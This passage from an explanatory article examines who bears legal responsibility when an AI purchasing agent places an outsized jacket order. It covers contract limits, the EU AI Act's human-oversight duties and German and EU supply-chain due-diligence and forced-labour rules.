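The Model Law's drafters disagreed about whether a special rule was wise. UNCITRAL records a concern that it could interfere with countries' existing contract law, so the article is optional.

A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by agreeing on limits with its suppliers. The retailer's contract could state that no order above 2,000 jackets is binding until a named person confirms it. The limit has to be in the contract itself. Quoine had warned on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts found that the warning gave it no right to cancel them.

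The retailer might also try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent. The Model Law does not affect such claims, so they depend on the contract between the two companies and on other law.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Contract law determines who pays for the order, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise the agent. The European Union's AI Act requires human supervision for some uses of AI. Its strictest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, and only a few of these are common in supply chains.

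| Use of AI | Likely status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Giving warehouse workers tasks based on their individual behaviour or traits | High-risk |
| Monitoring and evaluating drivers' performance | High-risk |
| Acting as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | High-risk |
| Forecasting demand and ordering stock | Not on the high-risk list |
| Ranking companies as possible suppliers | Not on the high-risk list |

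Some uses are borderline. Software that moves ten workers to another area because parcels are piling up there may fall outside the high-risk list, but it probably falls within it if it chooses those ten by how fast each has been working. Ranking haulage companies seems to be outside the list, but a system that selects individual freelance drivers could be high-risk because the employment category also covers access to self-employment.

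Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system works, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

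These articles deal with two of the things the planner needed, information and authority. Neither sets a minimum time for checking a decision, so a supervisor with good training and a stop button could still have only 72 seconds to check one.

The duties were scheduled to apply to the uses in the table from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

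Articles 14 and 26 do not seem to apply to the jacket agent. They would require the retailer to provide trained human oversight for software that rates its packers, but would not require anyone to look at a $200,000 order. The Act mainly addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights, which an ordinary purchase rarely threatens directly. When a purchase does, as with forced labour, other laws apply.

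### The duty to check suppliers

Due-diligence laws require companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and to act on what they find. Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act has applied since 2023 and now covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. They must analyse risks, take preventive measures, run a complaints procedure and respond to abuses. The Act requires companies to make an appropriate effort but does not require them to guarantee that their supply chains are free of abuses.

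The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive imposes similar duties, but amendments agreed in December 2025 delay it until July 2029 and limit it to much larger companies. EU companies are covered only if they have more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in annual turnover, so many retailers that buy through AI agents will fall outside it.

Neither law exempts a decision because software made it. Article 10 of the Model Law sets out the general principle that a company does not escape the consequences of breaking a law merely because it used an automated system. The drafters considered requiring whoever operates the system to make it comply, but focused on the contracting companies instead because the operator may be an outside provider.

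Software can still affect whether a company has done enough. If the retailer's ranking used only price and delivery, and nobody checked labour conditions separately, the retailer would struggle to show an appropriate effort. A program that searched news reports and complaints for signs of forced labour would help it show that effort, if someone acted on the warnings. If the program flagged the factory in March and nobody read the alert, the retailer could be worse off than with no program, because its own records would show that it had been warned.

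German law also partly settles who answers inside the company. The company must decide who monitors its risk management, for instance by appointing a human rights officer, and senior management must find out about that person's work at least once a year. The planner who approved the jackets would be an odd choice for this role because they have no power over which factories the company uses.

A factory that receives ten times its normal order, with the normal deadline, might force its workers to do overtime, or it might pass the work to a subcontractor that nobody has inspected. The German Act expects companies to consider their own purchasing practices when they try to prevent abuses, so the quantity the agent calculated could also become part of the human rights case. The retailer cannot always solve the problem by dropping the factory, because the Act treats ending a business relationship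 as a last resort, after attempts to correct the abuse have failed or where nothing milder would work.

From December 2027, a separate EU regulation will ban the sale of goods made with forced labour, whatever the size of the company. The ban applies to the product, so the jackets would be illegal to sell even if the retailer had tried in good faith to check the factory. The retailer would have to withdraw its unsold jackets, which could be most of the 10,000 its agent ordered instead of what was left of the usual 1,000.
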